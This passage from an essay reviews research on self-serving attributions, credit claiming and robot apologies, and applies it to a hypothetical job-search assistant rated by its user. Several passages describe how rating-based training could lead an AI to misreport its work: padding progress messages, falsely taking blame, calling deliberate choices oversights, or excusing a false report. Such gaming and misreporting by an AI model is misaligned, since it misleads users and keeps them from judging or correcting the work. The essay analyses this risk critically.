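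The stories also leave out any explanation from the firm. The store never tells Pat that its new brackets made the shelf so solid, or that Pat must have overtightened the screws. One of the experiments on failed services comes closer to including one. A customer designs a pair of sports shoes with an employee's help, the wrong model arrives, and the employee can't tell whether production made the mistake or the customer entered the wrong details. The experiment didn't include an employee who confidently named either cause, which might have changed whom the customer blamed.

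## Companies and politicians explaining their own results

Publicly traded companies must report to their shareholders every year, and the report usually opens with a letter in which the chairman or chief executive explains how the business did and why. Shareholders can sell their shares or vote against the directors, so the writer has a reason to care whom they credit or blame. Members of Congress are in much the same position when they tell voters who got the money for a new fire station. An AI assistant is too when it summarizes a job search just before the user sees a rating form.

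### What managers tell shareholders

Bettman and Weitz (1983), in *Attributions in the Board Room*, classified the causes that managers gave for their results in the letters of 181 annual reports published in 1972 and 1974, using dimensions much like Weiner's. Managers cited external, temporary and uncontrollable causes more often for bad results than for good ones. Tsang (2002), in *Self-Serving Attributions in Corporate Annual Reports*, repeated the study with 208 Singaporean reports from 1985, a recession year, and 1994, a boom year, and found the same general pattern. Asian samples show only a weak self-serving bias in psychologists' tests, so the pattern in letters may come more from the occasion than from the writers' personalities.

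An honest letter could show the same pattern. Suppose a firm's managers add four percentage points to profit growth every year, while the economy adds ten in a boom and subtracts ten in a slump. Profits rise 14% in the boom and fall 6% in the slump. An accurate letter would credit the managers with some of the rise and blame the economy for all of the fall, because the managers helped in both years.

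In this example, the letter to check is the one from the good year, because an accurate writer would credit the economy with ten of the fourteen points, while a self-serving one would leave out the economy's contribution. A researcher can't tell the two apart just by counting how often managers mention outside causes. The researcher would also need an independent measure of the economy's effect, such as the results of similar firms in the same year.

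A letter may be sincere even if it leaves out the boom, since Miller and Ross's point about people who expect to succeed also applies to managers. Researchers who study annual reports call this the informational explanation, while the motivational explanation is that managers want to look good. Bettman and Weitz's data did not clearly favour either. Staw, MacKechnie and Puffer (1983), in *The justification of organizational performance*, presented evidence for the motivational explanation, while Tsang's Singaporean letters fitted the informational one better. Clapham and Schwenk (1991), in *Self-serving attributions, managerial cognition, and company performance*, considered it well established that managers take credit for good outcomes, but said researchers still disagreed about whether they do so to manage impressions.

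This dispute matters less to someone designing a rating system than to a psychologist, because shareholders who read about the plan but not the boom will overrate the managers whether or not the managers believed what they wrote.

### Credit that voters can't check

Politics is an easier place to study whether such accounts change anyone's mind, because researchers can show people a claim and ask what they think of the politician. Grimmer, Messing and Westwood (2012), in *How Words and Money Cultivate a Personal Vote*, started from the point that most constituents don't know what the government has spent locally, let alone who arranged it, so legislators have to tell them. Political scientists had overlooked this when they assumed that money spent in a district earns its representative support.

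Grimmer and colleagues used records of real messages and experiments to show that legislators won more support by claiming credit for spending than by sending other nonpartisan messages. The number of claims mattered more than the sums. According to Brown University's Watson Institute, such research suggests that citizens reward a legislator for a $100,000 project about as much as for a $10 million one. A legislator with ten small grants could therefore do better than a colleague with one grant worth far more.

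People might ignore the size of a grant because they don't care about it or because they don't know what counts as large. Alan Gerber, Eric Patashnik and Patrick Tucker tested this in *How Voters Use Contextual Information to Reward and Punish* by telling respondents how a grant compared with the average one awarded that year. With this benchmark, size made a clear difference. Respondents were also more willing to punish a legislator for a below-average grant than to reward one for an above-average grant.

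The bookkeeper has the same difficulty with an assistant that reports sending forty applications. Forty sounds like a lot of work to someone who may have no idea how many a typical search takes, or how many of the forty were any good. An assistant could also split one piece of work into six progress messages. If users respond as the constituents in Grimmer and colleagues' study did, six messages would earn it more credit than one, and training on user ratings would favour sending more messages over doing more work.

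How often members of Congress claim credit is only weakly related to how effective they are as legislators. In *Credit Claiming and Accountability for Legislative Effectiveness*, Simas, Kistner and colleagues (2025) used software to identify credit claims in 14 years of members' newsletters, tweets and Facebook posts. They compared the number of claims with a score for how well each member moved bills towards becoming law. Members with a 10% higher score made about 2% more claims. But in a January 2025 draft that covered six years of messages, Simas and colleagues had reported that the share of a member's messages claiming credit explained only 1–2% of the variation in effectiveness, so a voter would learn very little about a legislator's effectiveness from how often they claimed credit.

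People still tend to believe the boasts. Simas and colleagues showed 1,380 Americans made-up posts by fictional state representatives. Some posts only supported a cause, such as better-equipped fire stations. Others claimed that the representative had won a stated sum for it, or had got a bill introduced or passed. When asked whether the legislator meant it, nearly 60% of the people who saw a claim about money or a bill chose one of the more trusting answers, about the same as for the posts that only supported the cause.

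The claims also made Democratic legislators look more effective. Republican respondents rated these legislators' effectiveness at 0.57, on a scale from 0 to 1, after a claim about money and 0.49 after a statement of support. Claims by Republican legislators made almost no difference to respondents of either party. In an earlier experiment with 1,000 people, which used vaguer claims, claiming an achievement did no better than taking a position. People seem to reward a claim only when it includes some detail, and nobody in these experiments could check whether the detail was true.

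Outside the experiments, members of Congress who claimed more credit were no more popular overall. Simas and colleagues think this is because hardly anyone sees the claims. They estimate that probably under 5% of constituents follow their member online or subscribe to the newsletter. In the 2021–22 Congress, a House member's average Facebook post got about 892 views, while the average post claiming credit for local spending got 112.

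An assistant doesn't have this difficulty, since the person who rates it is the person it has just written to. Its situation is much closer to the experiments, where every respondent read the claim and then gave a score, than to Congress. It also has no opponent who might expose an exaggeration, though even opponents may do this less than voters would hope. *Three Essays on Information and Accountability in American Politics* (Hanley, 2022) proves in a formal model of an election that challenging inflated claims is worthwhile less often than one might expect.

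### When the audience already has a culprit

People may favour one explanation for a failure before anyone offers them an excuse. *Shifting the Blame* (Maestas, Atkeson and colleagues, 2008) describes how national, state and local officials all tried to shift the blame to other levels of government after Hurricane Katrina flooded New Orleans in August 2005. Many Americans were also inclined to blame a particular political party. Neil Malhotra and Alexander Kuo wanted to know how much that inclination determined whom people blamed, and whether information about the officials could weaken it.

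They asked people to rank seven public officials by how much each deserved blame for the deaths and damage in New Orleans. Some respondents saw the officials' parties, some saw their job titles, and some saw both. The sample was 397 adults, representative of the whole country, who answered online in May 2006, according to START's *Assigning Blame*, a record of the data kept by a US consortium that studies terrorism. A national sample suited the question because people far from the city had also formed opinions about the officials.

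Party labels led people to blame officials of the other party, while job titles led them to make what Malhotra and Kuo call more principled judgments, based on what each official was responsible for. In a related paper, *Partisan Polarization and Blame Attribution in a Federal System*, Malhotra (2008) found that the titles moved Republicans and Democrats in the same direction. We would expect this if both groups were learning who had been in charge of what. If they had only been looking for reasons to blame the other party, the titles should have driven them further apart.

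Healy, Kuo and Malhotra (2014) point out in *Partisan Bias in Blame Attribution* that a party label can help people judge a policy, because parties differ over policies. The label is likely to be less informative, and more distorting, when people are judging how well someone handled a crisis.

Users of an assistant tend to side with themselves, as partisans side with their party. A bookkeeper inclined to blame the assistant for a failed job search might judge more fairly after seeing a plain list showing that the assistant was responsible for choosing firms and meeting deadlines, and the bookkeeper for practice and interviews. In the Katrina study, though, the researchers supplied the job titles and had nothing to gain from the answers. If the assistant writes "interview preparation was your responsibility" after a failure, it may be just as accurate, but the user has reason to wonder why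 it chose to mention this. The experiment doesn't show how much of the benefit would remain if users had that suspicion.

### Taking the blame

Fiona Lee, Christopher Peterson and Larissa Tiedens compared the explanations in companies' annual reports from 1975 to 1995 with their later share prices. After poor performance, shares did better over the following year when managers gave specific reasons that were internal to the company and within its control than when they blamed outside causes. The Business Journal's *Companies Benefit by Accepting Blame for Poor Performance* quotes Lee as saying that taking responsibility "makes the organization appear more in control".

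Tiedens gave a similar reason in the finance magazine CFO, saying that a company that helped cause a problem can also help solve it. A chief executive who instead blames the losses on a strong dollar implies to shareholders that the losses will continue for as long as the dollar stays strong.

But the letters may only have described problems that would have affected share prices anyway. Suppose one firm lost money because it botched a factory move, and another because customers are giving up its product. If both managers are honest, the first blames the firm and the second blames the market. A year later the factory is running and the first firm's shares have recovered, while the second firm's customers are still leaving. Accepting blame would then be associated with a higher share price, even if no investor had read either letter. The delay fits this explanation fairly well, since investors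 impressed by a confession could have bought the shares on the day they read it.

Experiments avoid this problem by giving different people different explanations of the same failure. Miller and Reeves (2021) did this in *Pass the buck or the buck stops here*, using simplified and real-world cases of elected executives responding to crises. Executives who accepted responsibility kept more public support than those who shifted it to others. This seems to be because people thought better of them as leaders, which is close to what Lee proposed for companies.

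The result may depend on the speaker being in charge. *Who Ought to Be Blamed*, a study of roles in organisations, found that leaders get more blame for failures than people in other positions, but not more credit for successes. People in lower positions get more credit than blame. An executive who blames someone or something else is therefore arguing against what the audience expects of the role. A user may see an assistant as the manager of the job search or as a junior helper, and if the same pattern holds, users would accept an excuse more readily from the helper.

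Shareholders also have one less reason to doubt a manager who accepts blame, at least until managers learn that accepting it benefits them. A manager who blames the economy may be describing the facts or trying to keep the job, and by the logic of discounting, the second possibility should make shareholders trust the explanation less.

In a 1984 paper, Salancik and Meindl compared the reasons that chief executives gave for their results over 18 years in firms with steady results and firms with erratic ones. They assumed that managers of the erratic firms had little real control. Those managers should have had the most cause to blame events, yet they claimed responsibility for both good and bad results more than the managers of steady firms did, and seemed reluctant to blame outside events for poor performance. Salancik and Meindl concluded that the managers of erratic firms were trying to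 appear in control.

If that is right, the managers who wrote these letters blamed themselves for their own benefit, and the facts don't support the blame. This conclusion assumes that erratic results are a sign of weak control. Bold or careless managers can also produce erratic results, and if they did so here, they were telling the truth. But the study shows why a developer can't assume that an agent is being candid when it takes the blame.

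### Mistakes and dishonesty

Accepting all the blame does not always work best. Earlier experiments had produced conflicting results on whether an apology should include an excuse, and Kim, Dirks and colleagues (2006), in *When More Blame is Better than Less*, suspected that the answer depended on what the speaker had done. They showed 189 college students a video and asked them to act as a manager deciding whether to hire an accountant who had misfiled a tax return in a previous job.

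The video had four versions. The misfiled return raised doubts about either the accountant's competence or integrity. The accountant always apologised, and either took the blame or attributed the misfiling to outside causes. Taking the blame restored more trust than blaming outside causes when competence was in doubt, but less when integrity was in doubt.

Kim and colleagues explain this by how much people think a single act reveals about a person. One mistake is weak evidence of an accountant's incompetence, since good accountants sometimes make mistakes, but one falsified return suggests that the accountant is dishonest because honest accountants hardly ever falsify returns.

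Some invented numbers show how large the difference can be. Suppose 10% of accountants are incompetent and get 30% of difficult returns wrong, while competent ones get 10% wrong. After one wrong return, the chance that the accountant is incompetent rises from 10% to 25%. Now suppose 10% are dishonest and falsify 5% of returns, while honest ones falsify 0.1%. After one falsified return, the chance that the accountant is dishonest rises from 10% to about 85%.

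Suppose also that an excuse, when the listener believes it, lowers suspicion back to 10%. An excuse can then lower suspicion of the accountant who made a mistake by at most 15 points. For the one who falsified a return, it can lower suspicion by 75 points, so an excuse that only one listener in five believes still lowers it by 15 points on average. Taking the blame for a mistake also has its own advantage, since someone who admits to not knowing a rule can promise to learn it, while admitting to dishonesty mostly confirms what listeners suspected. This fits Kim and colleagues' conclusion that after a breach of integrity an excuse may be worth making even if people are likely to question it.

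An assistant can fail in competence, as when it misses twelve deadlines, or in honesty, as when it tells the bookkeeper that the letters have gone out though it knows they haven't. On this evidence, it would do best to write "I misread the dates" in the first case, but would do better to blame the email provider in the second. The second case is also where a developer would most want the truth. The students, though, watched one short video about a stranger and compared two kinds of apology. None of the four versions had the accountant stay silent or flatly deny fault. The students also knew that an accountant can lie. A user who assumes that software only makes mistakes may treat a false report as one more error and be more forgiving.

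### What the assistant could write after a failed search

Suppose that the job search failed almost entirely because firms stopped hiring, though the assistant had also missed some deadlines and the bookkeeper had skipped some practice. Each of the following messages would reach the user just before the rating:

| What the assistant writes | What the user could check it against | What it suggests about another search |
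|---|---|---|
| "Most local firms froze hiring in March." | News reports and the firms' websites | It will fail too while the freeze lasts |
| "You skipped four practice sessions." | The user's own memory | It may go better if the user practises |
| "I missed twelve deadlines and now check them daily." | The dates on the adverts and letters | The assistant has fixed a fault |
| "I aimed at the wrong firms and will choose better ones." | Very little | The assistant can do better |

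The hiring freeze is the true explanation, and a user can verify it. But it is also the excuse a self-interested speaker would choose, and it offers no prospect of a better result. Gerber, Patashnik and Tucker's finding suggests that adding a benchmark could make the explanation more convincing. If similar users usually get an offer from forty applications and almost none did this spring, the user can see that the assistant did no worse than others.

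The assistant's claim that it aimed at the wrong firms is false, but it has most of the features that made explanations effective in these studies. The user can't easily disprove it, it seems to go against the assistant's interest, and it implies that the assistant controls the outcome. It also concerns competence, and Kim and colleagues found that taking the blame restored more trust after failures of that kind. If users respond to software as they do to accountants and governors, they could rate this explanation the highest of the four. The bookkeeper would then start a second search while the firms were still not hiring.

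## Robots that blame the user or themselves

Researchers have tested directly whether people respond to a robot's excuses and confessions in this way. In a typical experiment, a person and a robot do a task that the researchers make sure goes badly, the robot says whose fault it was, and the person rates the robot. The researchers randomly assign the account each person hears, which avoids the difficulty of interpreting letters to shareholders. However, most of the tasks are short games with little at stake.

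### A rigged sixth place

In *I think you are doing a bad job!*, van der Hoorn, Neerincx and de Graaf (2021) had 60 students each play a game with Pepper, a humanoid robot. The student and Pepper took turns counting the objects in ten pictures. The students believed they were competing against other human-robot teams and that finishing in the top three would enter them in a draw for a gift card. The screen always ranked them sixth, however well they did. An experimenter behind a room divider controlled what Pepper said.

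The screen also gave each player's own score. Half the students saw that they had done worse than Pepper, and half saw that Pepper had done worse. Pepper then said either "I think I am doing a bad job" or "I think you are doing a bad job". This made four groups of 15:

| Who had the lower score | Pepper blamed itself | Pepper blamed the student |
|---|---|---|
| The student | False | True |
| Pepper | True | False |

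In a second round, the students judged whether five pictures contained more black or more white. Pepper disagreed with them on four of the five, and the researchers counted how often the students switched to its answer. The students then filled in a questionnaire out of Pepper's sight.

Van der Hoorn and colleagues report their results as F values, which compare the difference between groups with the ordinary variation among people in the same group. If it made no difference whom Pepper blamed, F would average about 1, and in an experiment of this size it would exceed 4 about one time in twenty. F also grows with the number of participants, so it doesn't directly give the size of a difference. The middle column of the table therefore shows the three clear results as the random-pick percentages used earlier for the self-serving bias, where 50% means no difference.

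| What the researchers measured | F for whom Pepper blamed | How often a student who heard self-blame gives the higher rating | F for whether the blame was correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friendliness | 19.92 | 79% | 0.23 |
| Social trust (whether Pepper seemed trustworthy) | 8.71 | 71% | 0.49 |
| Willingness to work with Pepper again | 6.76 | 68% | 1.76 |
| Switching to Pepper's answers | 3.45 | No clear difference | 0.25 |
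| Trust in Pepper's performance | 2.31 | No clear difference | 0.03 |

Students who heard Pepper blame itself found it friendlier and more trustworthy and were more willing to work with it again, but they did not clearly trust its performance more. Some said afterwards that they had assumed Pepper had sensors for counting objects, which may have kept their trust in its abilities steady whatever it said. A developer who asks users "did you like working with the assistant?" might therefore see a larger effect of self-blame than one who asks "was it good at the job?"

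None of the F values in the last column comes near 4, so the researchers found no sign that correct blame led to better ratings than incorrect blame. But with 30 people in each group, a test misses a real difference of half a standard deviation about half the time, so accuracy may still have mattered somewhat.

Students rated Pepper as friendlier when it blamed itself than when it blamed them, whoever had done worse. The published F values imply a difference of between 1.0 and 1.3 standard deviations, both when the student had done worse and Pepper's self-blame was false, and when Pepper had done worse and its self-blame was true.

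Van der Hoorn and colleagues also suggest that self-blame may be especially likeable when it is false, but the evidence for this is much weaker. The pattern for friendliness fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.056, when the usual threshold is 0.05). And because Pepper could blame itself falsely only when it had the higher score, the students may simply have preferred a robot that had played well. The same problem affects a significant result on how human Pepper seemed. It seemed more human when it wrongly blamed itself or rightly blamed the student, and in both cases it had the higher score.

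The students could also see from the screen that the self-blame was false. When the better player says "I am doing a bad job" to someone who has just lost a game for the team, that person may take it as kindness, much as they would from a friend. A bookkeeper has no such display to check, and might believe an assistant that falsely blames itself.

### Whether self-blame helps or blaming others hurts

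Pepper blamed someone in every group, so we can't tell from the ratings whether self-blame raised them or blaming the student lowered them. The students' reactions suggest that blaming the student explains at least part of the difference. Almost everyone Pepper blamed was indignant. When it blamed itself, a few students felt sorry for it and said things like "awww", but most ignored the remark.

In *Critic, compatriot, or chump?* (Groom, Chen and colleagues, 2010), participants taught a robot their personal preferences. The robot performed poorly and then blamed the participant, itself or the team. Participants reacted strongly against the robot that blamed them, and they preferred the one that blamed itself to the one that blamed the team. This preference is awkward for an honest assistant when both it and the user are at fault, such as when a job search fails after the assistant missed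 deadlines and the user skipped practice.

To separate the two effects, researchers need a machine that blames nobody. *Owning Mistakes Sincerely* (Mahmood, Fung and colleagues, 2022) included one in an online experiment in which 37 people ordered shopping through five simulated voice assistants. Each assistant confused two items whose names sound alike, such as a hair bow and an archery bow, and then corrected the order. One assistant didn't apologise. The others apologised either seriously or jokingly, and either took the blame or suggested that the engineering team had made an error in a system update.

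Participants found the assistant more likeable when it seriously took the blame (4.26 on a five-point scale) than when it didn't apologise (3.81) or when it seriously apologised but blamed the engineers (3.60). They were significantly less willing to use the assistant in future when it seriously blamed the engineers (3.24) than when it didn't apologise (3.81). No other difference in willingness was significant, including the one between taking the blame and not apologising.

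The way an assistant took the blame mattered too. The one that admitted the mistake but joked about English being unnatural for machines scored only 3.68 for likeability. These assistants had only a voice and a still picture, so the preference for self-blame doesn't seem to depend on sharing a room with a robot. *AI Apology* (2024), a review of the wider research, reports that most studies comparing self-blame with blaming something else favour self-blame, though at least one found no significant difference.

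Blaming outside circumstances may still be better than blaming the user. Mahmood and colleagues describe a driving-simulator experiment in which a voice in the car commented on the driving. Drivers felt more at ease, rated the car higher and paid better attention to the road when the voice blamed things like the road than when it blamed the driver. For a job-search assistant, the hiring freeze would be the equivalent outside cause. The experiments with Pepper and with Groom and colleagues' robot didn't test blaming an outside cause, so they can't show whether self-blame would work better.

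People's dislike of a robot that blames them fits the self-serving bias, which another experiment shows more directly. In *When the robot criticizes you* (2011), a robot taught 63 people a physical movement, then gave their attempts a good, neutral or bad verdict that the researchers had chosen at random. People who got a bad verdict tended to dismiss it and blame the robot, while those who got a good one tended to take the credit. Because the verdicts didn't depend on how well people had moved, it was often reasonable to dismiss a bad one, but people tended to accept good ones that were just as arbitrary.

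This means that a user whose assistant says "you skipped four practice sessions" may rate it lower for rudeness and also conclude that it gave bad advice about practice. The user may then assign it more of the responsibility than if it had said nothing.

### Whether people believe the account

Users may rate a machine more highly because they accept its explanation or because they like the way it talks. Most of these experiments measured only the rating, but Buchholz, Kulms and Kopp (2017), in *It's (Not) Your Fault! Blame and Trust Repair in Human-Agent Cooperation*, also asked people who they thought was responsible.

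Their 36 participants played a game like Tetris with Sam, an animated on-screen character. The researchers made the target score unreachable. Sam kept choosing an awkward U-shaped block, which left the participant with the other shape. In one version, Sam asked "What are you doing?" during the game and told the participant at the end that the loss was their fault. In the other, Sam asked "What am I doing?" At the end, it said that it was "somehow responsible" and that a virus had stopped it concentrating, then apologized and said this wouldn't happen again.

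| Five-point ratings, except where noted | Sam blamed itself | Sam blamed the participant |
|---|---|---|
| Trustworthiness | 3.81 | 2.55 |
| Wanting to play with Sam again | 4.00 | 2.33 |
| Competence | 3.12 | 2.90 |
| Coins entrusted to Sam afterwards, out of four | 3.47 | 2.50 |

The first two differences are large and statistically reliable, while the last two could be due to chance. Participants whom Sam blamed also felt more annoyed, indignant and ashamed, and less like teammates. Oddly, they felt more relieved, perhaps because the game was over.

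Buchholz and colleagues concluded that when an agent blames itself and tries to repair trust, people can go on cooperating with it without trusting or liking it less. The high ratings are consistent with that, but the experiment had no version in which Sam blamed nobody, and the researchers didn't measure trust before the loss. Sam's trustworthiness rating might have been 4.5 before it mentioned the virus. The experiment does show that self-blame did much better than blaming the participant. In the self-blame version, Sam accepted some of the fault, blamed a virus for the rest, apologised and made a promise, and any one of these could have produced the effect.

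Sam's account had much less effect on whom people held responsible. Over half the participants (53%) said they and Sam were equally responsible, and the answers did not differ significantly between the two versions. In an earlier trial with 29 people, in which Sam said nothing, 76% gave that answer. Of the 17 participants in the main experiment who singled out one player, about 12 agreed with Sam. If they had chosen at random, there would have been about a 7% chance of at least that many agreeing, so this is only weak evidence that Sam persuaded some of them.

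If this pattern is general, an agent's account of a failure can change its rating without changing how much responsibility users assign to it. A user could decide that the hiring freeze made the job search fail, read the assistant's apology, and still give it an extra star for being gracious. A developer who collected only ratings would not notice that the user hadn't believed the apology.

*Sorry, It Was My Fault* (Zhang, 2021) looked more closely at what viewers thought had gone wrong. Nearly 300 US students watched videos of NAO, a small humanoid robot, working as a healthcare assistant and making mistakes with prescription information. After a mistake, NAO apologised and blamed itself, apologised and blamed something else, denied fault, or did not mention the mistake. Each student saw three videos, which gave 743 usable sets of ratings.

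Apologising with self-blame led to more trust than denial after some failures but not others. When the robot NAO seemed to understand a request but handled it wrongly, viewers' trust in its competence averaged 8.09 after self-blame and 7.29 after denial, on an eleven-point scale. When it failed to carry out the request at all, trust was about the same after either response.

Zhang also asked viewers to judge the cause on Weiner's three dimensions. Viewers who thought the cause was temporary trusted NAO more, while those who placed it outside the robot did not. On this evidence, a machine gains more by convincing people that a fault will pass than by convincing them that someone else is to blame. This helps explain how self-blame can work. An assistant that says "I misread the dates and now check them daily" places the cause in itself but makes it sound temporary. The link is only a correlation,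 though, and people who already trusted NAO may have been readier to see its mistake as a one-off. Views about how long the cause would last also accounted for only about 8% of the variation in trust.

### A mistake or a decision

A machine that accepts responsibility can say that it failed to do something or that it decided not to. Kox, Hennekens and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Violations due to Error or Choice*, compared these explanations in a simulated military mission. A partner who could detect explosives led each of 44 students through a village or a forest. The partner was a four-legged robot for half the students and a human soldier for the other half. Partway through, a harmless but startling explosion went off just ahead.

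Each student went on two missions and heard a different explanation in each. In one, the partner said that it had failed to advise the student correctly because its sensor was too weak. In the other, it said that it had chosen the quickest route because they were losing time. Both times it admitted exposing the student to danger. The students rated three aspects of trust on a five-point scale before the explosion, after it, and after the explanation:

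| Aspect of trust | "My sensor was too weak" | "I chose the quickest route" |
|---|---|---|
| Ability | 4.0, then 2.4, then 3.0 | 4.2, then 2.4, then 2.8 |
| Benevolence (having the student's interests at heart) | 3.8, then 3.1, then 3.8 | 4.0, then 3.2, then 2.7 |
| Integrity | 3.9, then 3.0, then 3.8 | 4.1, then 3.1, then 3.2 |

After the sensor explanation, the students saw the partner as almost as well-meaning and principled as before the explosion. After the explanation about speed, they saw it as even less well-meaning than just after the explosion. They also liked the partner considerably less (F = 22.34), though they were not significantly less willing to take it on another mission. Some of the recovery may have come from walking on safely, since every group heard an explanation. That can't explain why the two explanations had different effects, because the students walked on in both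 missions.

Trust in the partner's ability also recovered after it admitted to a weak sensor, although Kox and colleagues had expected the admission to do little for it. This may be because the students saw the partner as separate from its equipment. One wrote that the robot "bases its decisions on what its sensors detect". If so, the partner benefited both from admitting a fault and from having the fault attributed to its sensor. An assistant could do something similar by writing "my search tool missed those adverts".

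The pattern was the same for the human and the robot, which supports using evidence about people to predict reactions to machines, at least when both are characters on a screen. The pattern also fits Kim and colleagues' finding about the accountant, since deliberately accepting a risk on someone else's behalf raises doubts about more than competence.

Users often can't tell a mistake from a decision. The students experienced the same explosion whichever explanation they heard. If a job-search assistant skipped twelve deadlines on purpose, to spend its time on a few large firms, these results suggest that it would get a better rating by calling the missed deadlines an oversight. The bookkeeper would then think the assistant was careless and wouldn't know to ask for a different strategy. The penalty for a deliberate choice might be smaller if the assistant had made it for the bookkeeper's own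 good. In the mission, the partner had put speed ahead of the student's safety, which is harder to forgive.

### After a failed job search

Pepper's remark is close to the worst way to tell someone about a shared failure. Pepper told the student only that they were doing a bad job, without giving a reason or offering help. Sam told participants that they should have placed the blocks differently, but not where. Some participants asked for suggestions, and for praise as well as criticism. An assistant that blamed the bookkeeper this bluntly would probably lose ratings even if it was right. The experiments don't show what would happen if it instead wrote "the two firms that gave feedback both mentioned the salary question, so let's practise that one". This also attributes part of the failure to the user, but it gives a reason the user can check and something to do about it.

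False self-blame is the more worrying possibility, because users have little reason to complain about it. If a bookkeeper lost a job offer by arriving late to an interview, "I should have reminded you earlier" may get a better score than "you arrived late". Training on those scores could then teach the assistant to apologize this way whether or not it had sent a reminder. The students who played with Pepper lost at most a chance at a ten-euro gift card, and van der Hoorn and colleagues suspect that some found it funny when the robot blamed the wrong player. A bookkeeper who had gone two months without a salary would find misplaced blame less funny, and might value accuracy more than the students did because it would help them know what to change.

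Assistants may also have less to gain from self-blame if they seem more like software than like a colleague. Mahmood and colleagues report research by Kim and Song that compared an agent with a picture of a person that called itself "I" and an agent with a picture of a computer that called itself an algorithm. The humanlike agent repaired trust better when it took full responsibility, while the machinelike one did better when it blamed outside causes for part of the problem. A chatbot based on a language model has features of both, since it usually writes "I" but has no face. *Who's Sorry Now* (2025), a study of chatbots' apologies, found that users divide responsibility for an AI system's errors among its code, its programmers and others. A chatbot's statement that it was at fault may therefore mean little to someone who thinks the company made the mistake.

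Most of the experiments had a single failure or a single short game, whereas a user might rate the same assistant after many tasks, from tax returns to holiday bookings. Tabatabaei, Kostakos and Johal (2026), in *Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)*, tested repeated failures by having 54 people solve six puzzles with a robot arm. In three of the puzzles, the arm froze, put a piece in the wrong place or failed to grip one. People rated the robot higher when it acknowledged the failure than when it ignored it, even if it said only that something might have gone wrong. These admissions were true, and when the robot identified a misplaced or dropped piece it also corrected the mistake, so its highest ratings may have come partly from the repair.

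Repeatedly admitting fault may also tire people. In *Effects of blame on trust in human robot interaction*, Kaniarasu and Steinfeld (2014) compared robots that blamed the user, themselves or the team after errors, and concluded that whom the robot blames affects trust. Van der Hoorn and colleagues cite the study as evidence that people trust a robot more when it admits mistakes, but Buchholz and colleagues say it found no significant difference in trust between the three kinds of blame. They suggest that a robot that keeps apologising may seem unreliable.

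Promises carry a clearer risk. Tabatabaei and colleagues describe an experiment by Nesset and colleagues in which a robot promised to do better and then failed again. Trust fell further than when the robot had said nothing about its first failure. If an assistant tells the bookkeeper that it chose the wrong firms and will choose better ones, it may get a good score for the first search. But the assistant can't control the hiring freeze, and if the freeze makes the second search fail too, the assistant will have broken its promise.

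## How users divide credit and blame with an AI

When a machine apologizes for a failure or blames someone for it, the user may already have decided whose fault it was. To judge how much the apology or accusation changes the user's mind, we need to know how people divide credit and blame when the machine says nothing about who was responsible. The experimental results on this seem to conflict. In some experiments, people claim credit and avoid blame. In others, they credit a machine far more than they blame it, or accept blame they could have passed on.

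### Working with a machine

In *Do We Blame it on the Machine?* (2022), Jia, Wu and Sundar sent 31 students to find three hidden treasures as fast as they could, using a smartphone app to navigate. The researchers had encouraged the students to think of the app as an intelligent teammate. Afterwards, a report told each student that they had placed either 1st or 68th out of 74 treasure hunters, but the researchers had assigned these ranks at random.

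Winners tended to report more control than losers, as self-serving players would, but the difference fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.06). Self-serving players would also have blamed the app for a loss, but whether players won or lost made no significant difference to how far they saw the app as acting deliberately.

Students who described themselves as less sociable came closest to the predicted pattern, but they showed only half of it. They felt more in control after a win than after a loss, but they also tended to see the app as less deliberate after a loss. They seem to have credited both themselves and the app for a win and blamed neither for a loss. Winning or losing had less effect on these judgments among more sociable students.

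With so few players, a test misses a difference of half a standard deviation about three times in four, so the experiment can't rule out an ordinary self-serving bias. The questions were also indirect, since players rated statements such as "I felt that I had control over the game process", which someone can agree with without claiming credit or accepting blame. The losers' report opened with the words "Not fast enough", which hints that the player was at fault. Jia and colleagues suggest that losing mattered too little to the players for them to play down their own part. The result did affect players' satisfaction, which winners rated 5.95 and losers 4.31 on a seven-point scale.

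People have more reason to protect their self-image when the task is a quiz. In *What to Blame?*, Coutts, Gerhards and Murad (2024) gave students feedback that combined their own performance with a teammate's, then asked them to estimate how well each of them had done. According to the University of Portsmouth's account, *New study shows how we distort our beliefs about others for convenience* (2024), 426 students took part. Those with a human partner gave good news more weight than bad news and so became too confident.

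Students gave too little weight to bad news about their partners as well as about themselves. Suppose good news should raise a student's estimate of each person's performance by ten points and bad news should lower it by ten. A student who lowers it by only five will rate both people five points too high after one piece of each. This bias made students reluctant to exchange a partner for another who might have been better, and it didn't lead them to blame their partners. If a bookkeeper treated an assistant this way, the bias would raise the bookkeeper's rating of the assistant over a run of mixed results, which is the opposite of what general research on self-serving bias led us to expect.

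Students gave good and bad news similar weight and judged themselves more accurately when their partner was what the university calls a "virtual robot". Zahra Murad, one of the researchers, concluded that overconfidence seems to be less of a problem when people work with a robot or an AI tool. But the paper's abstract describes the robot as a "random fundamental", meaning that a random quantity, not a working AI, replaced the teammate's ability. In a further experiment, people distorted their beliefs more when outcomes came from human actions. An assistant that chooses firms and writes letters is neither a person nor a random number, so users might respond to it as they would to either.

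### Judging someone else's case

Many studies of AI and blame ask people to judge a story about strangers. Longin, Bahrami and Deroy (2023), in *Intelligence brings responsibility*, had 746 people read about a driver whose car had an AI warning system. The system either gave a warning or was inactive, and the car either crashed or avoided the crash. Readers rated their agreement, from −100 to 100, that the driver and the AI were each responsible. The table shows how their ratings differed when the AI was active rather than inactive.

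| Outcome | Driver's responsibility | AI's responsibility |
|---|---|---|
| Crash | 28 points lower | 47 points higher |
| Crash avoided | 43 points lower | 137 points higher |

The active AI got far more credit than blame. Readers held it 68 points less responsible than the driver after a crash, but about equally responsible when the driver avoided the crash. It made no difference whether the AI spoke or vibrated the steering wheel. Readers also described the AI as a tool, although people don't usually think of tools as sharing responsibility.

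Longin and colleagues suggest that this could be an "other-serving bias", in which people see an adviser as having more control over good outcomes than over bad ones. Researchers had already found this bias with human advisers. Another possibility is that people demand clearer evidence of intention before they blame than before they praise. But readers may also have been judging sensibly, because if the AI's warning was correct and the driver crashed anyway, only the driver had failed.

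A second group of 194 people read about a crash in a car with a warning system that had no AI. They held the system no more responsible when it was active than when it was inactive. They rated the driver's responsibility 17 points lower when the system was active, although the main analysis couldn't distinguish this difference from chance. The group did not read about an avoided crash, so we can't tell whether they would also have given an ordinary alarm generous credit for avoiding one.

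### Taking part and looking on

These results are compatible, because the participants had different things at stake. The readers of the car story had no skill or reputation to defend, so they could credit the AI without losing any credit themselves. The treasure hunters had taken part, but the game hardly mattered. The quiz tested the students' own ability, and those with a human partner also had someone to compare themselves with. A machine may threaten people's pride less than a human partner does, because people don't expect to match a calculator at arithmetic.

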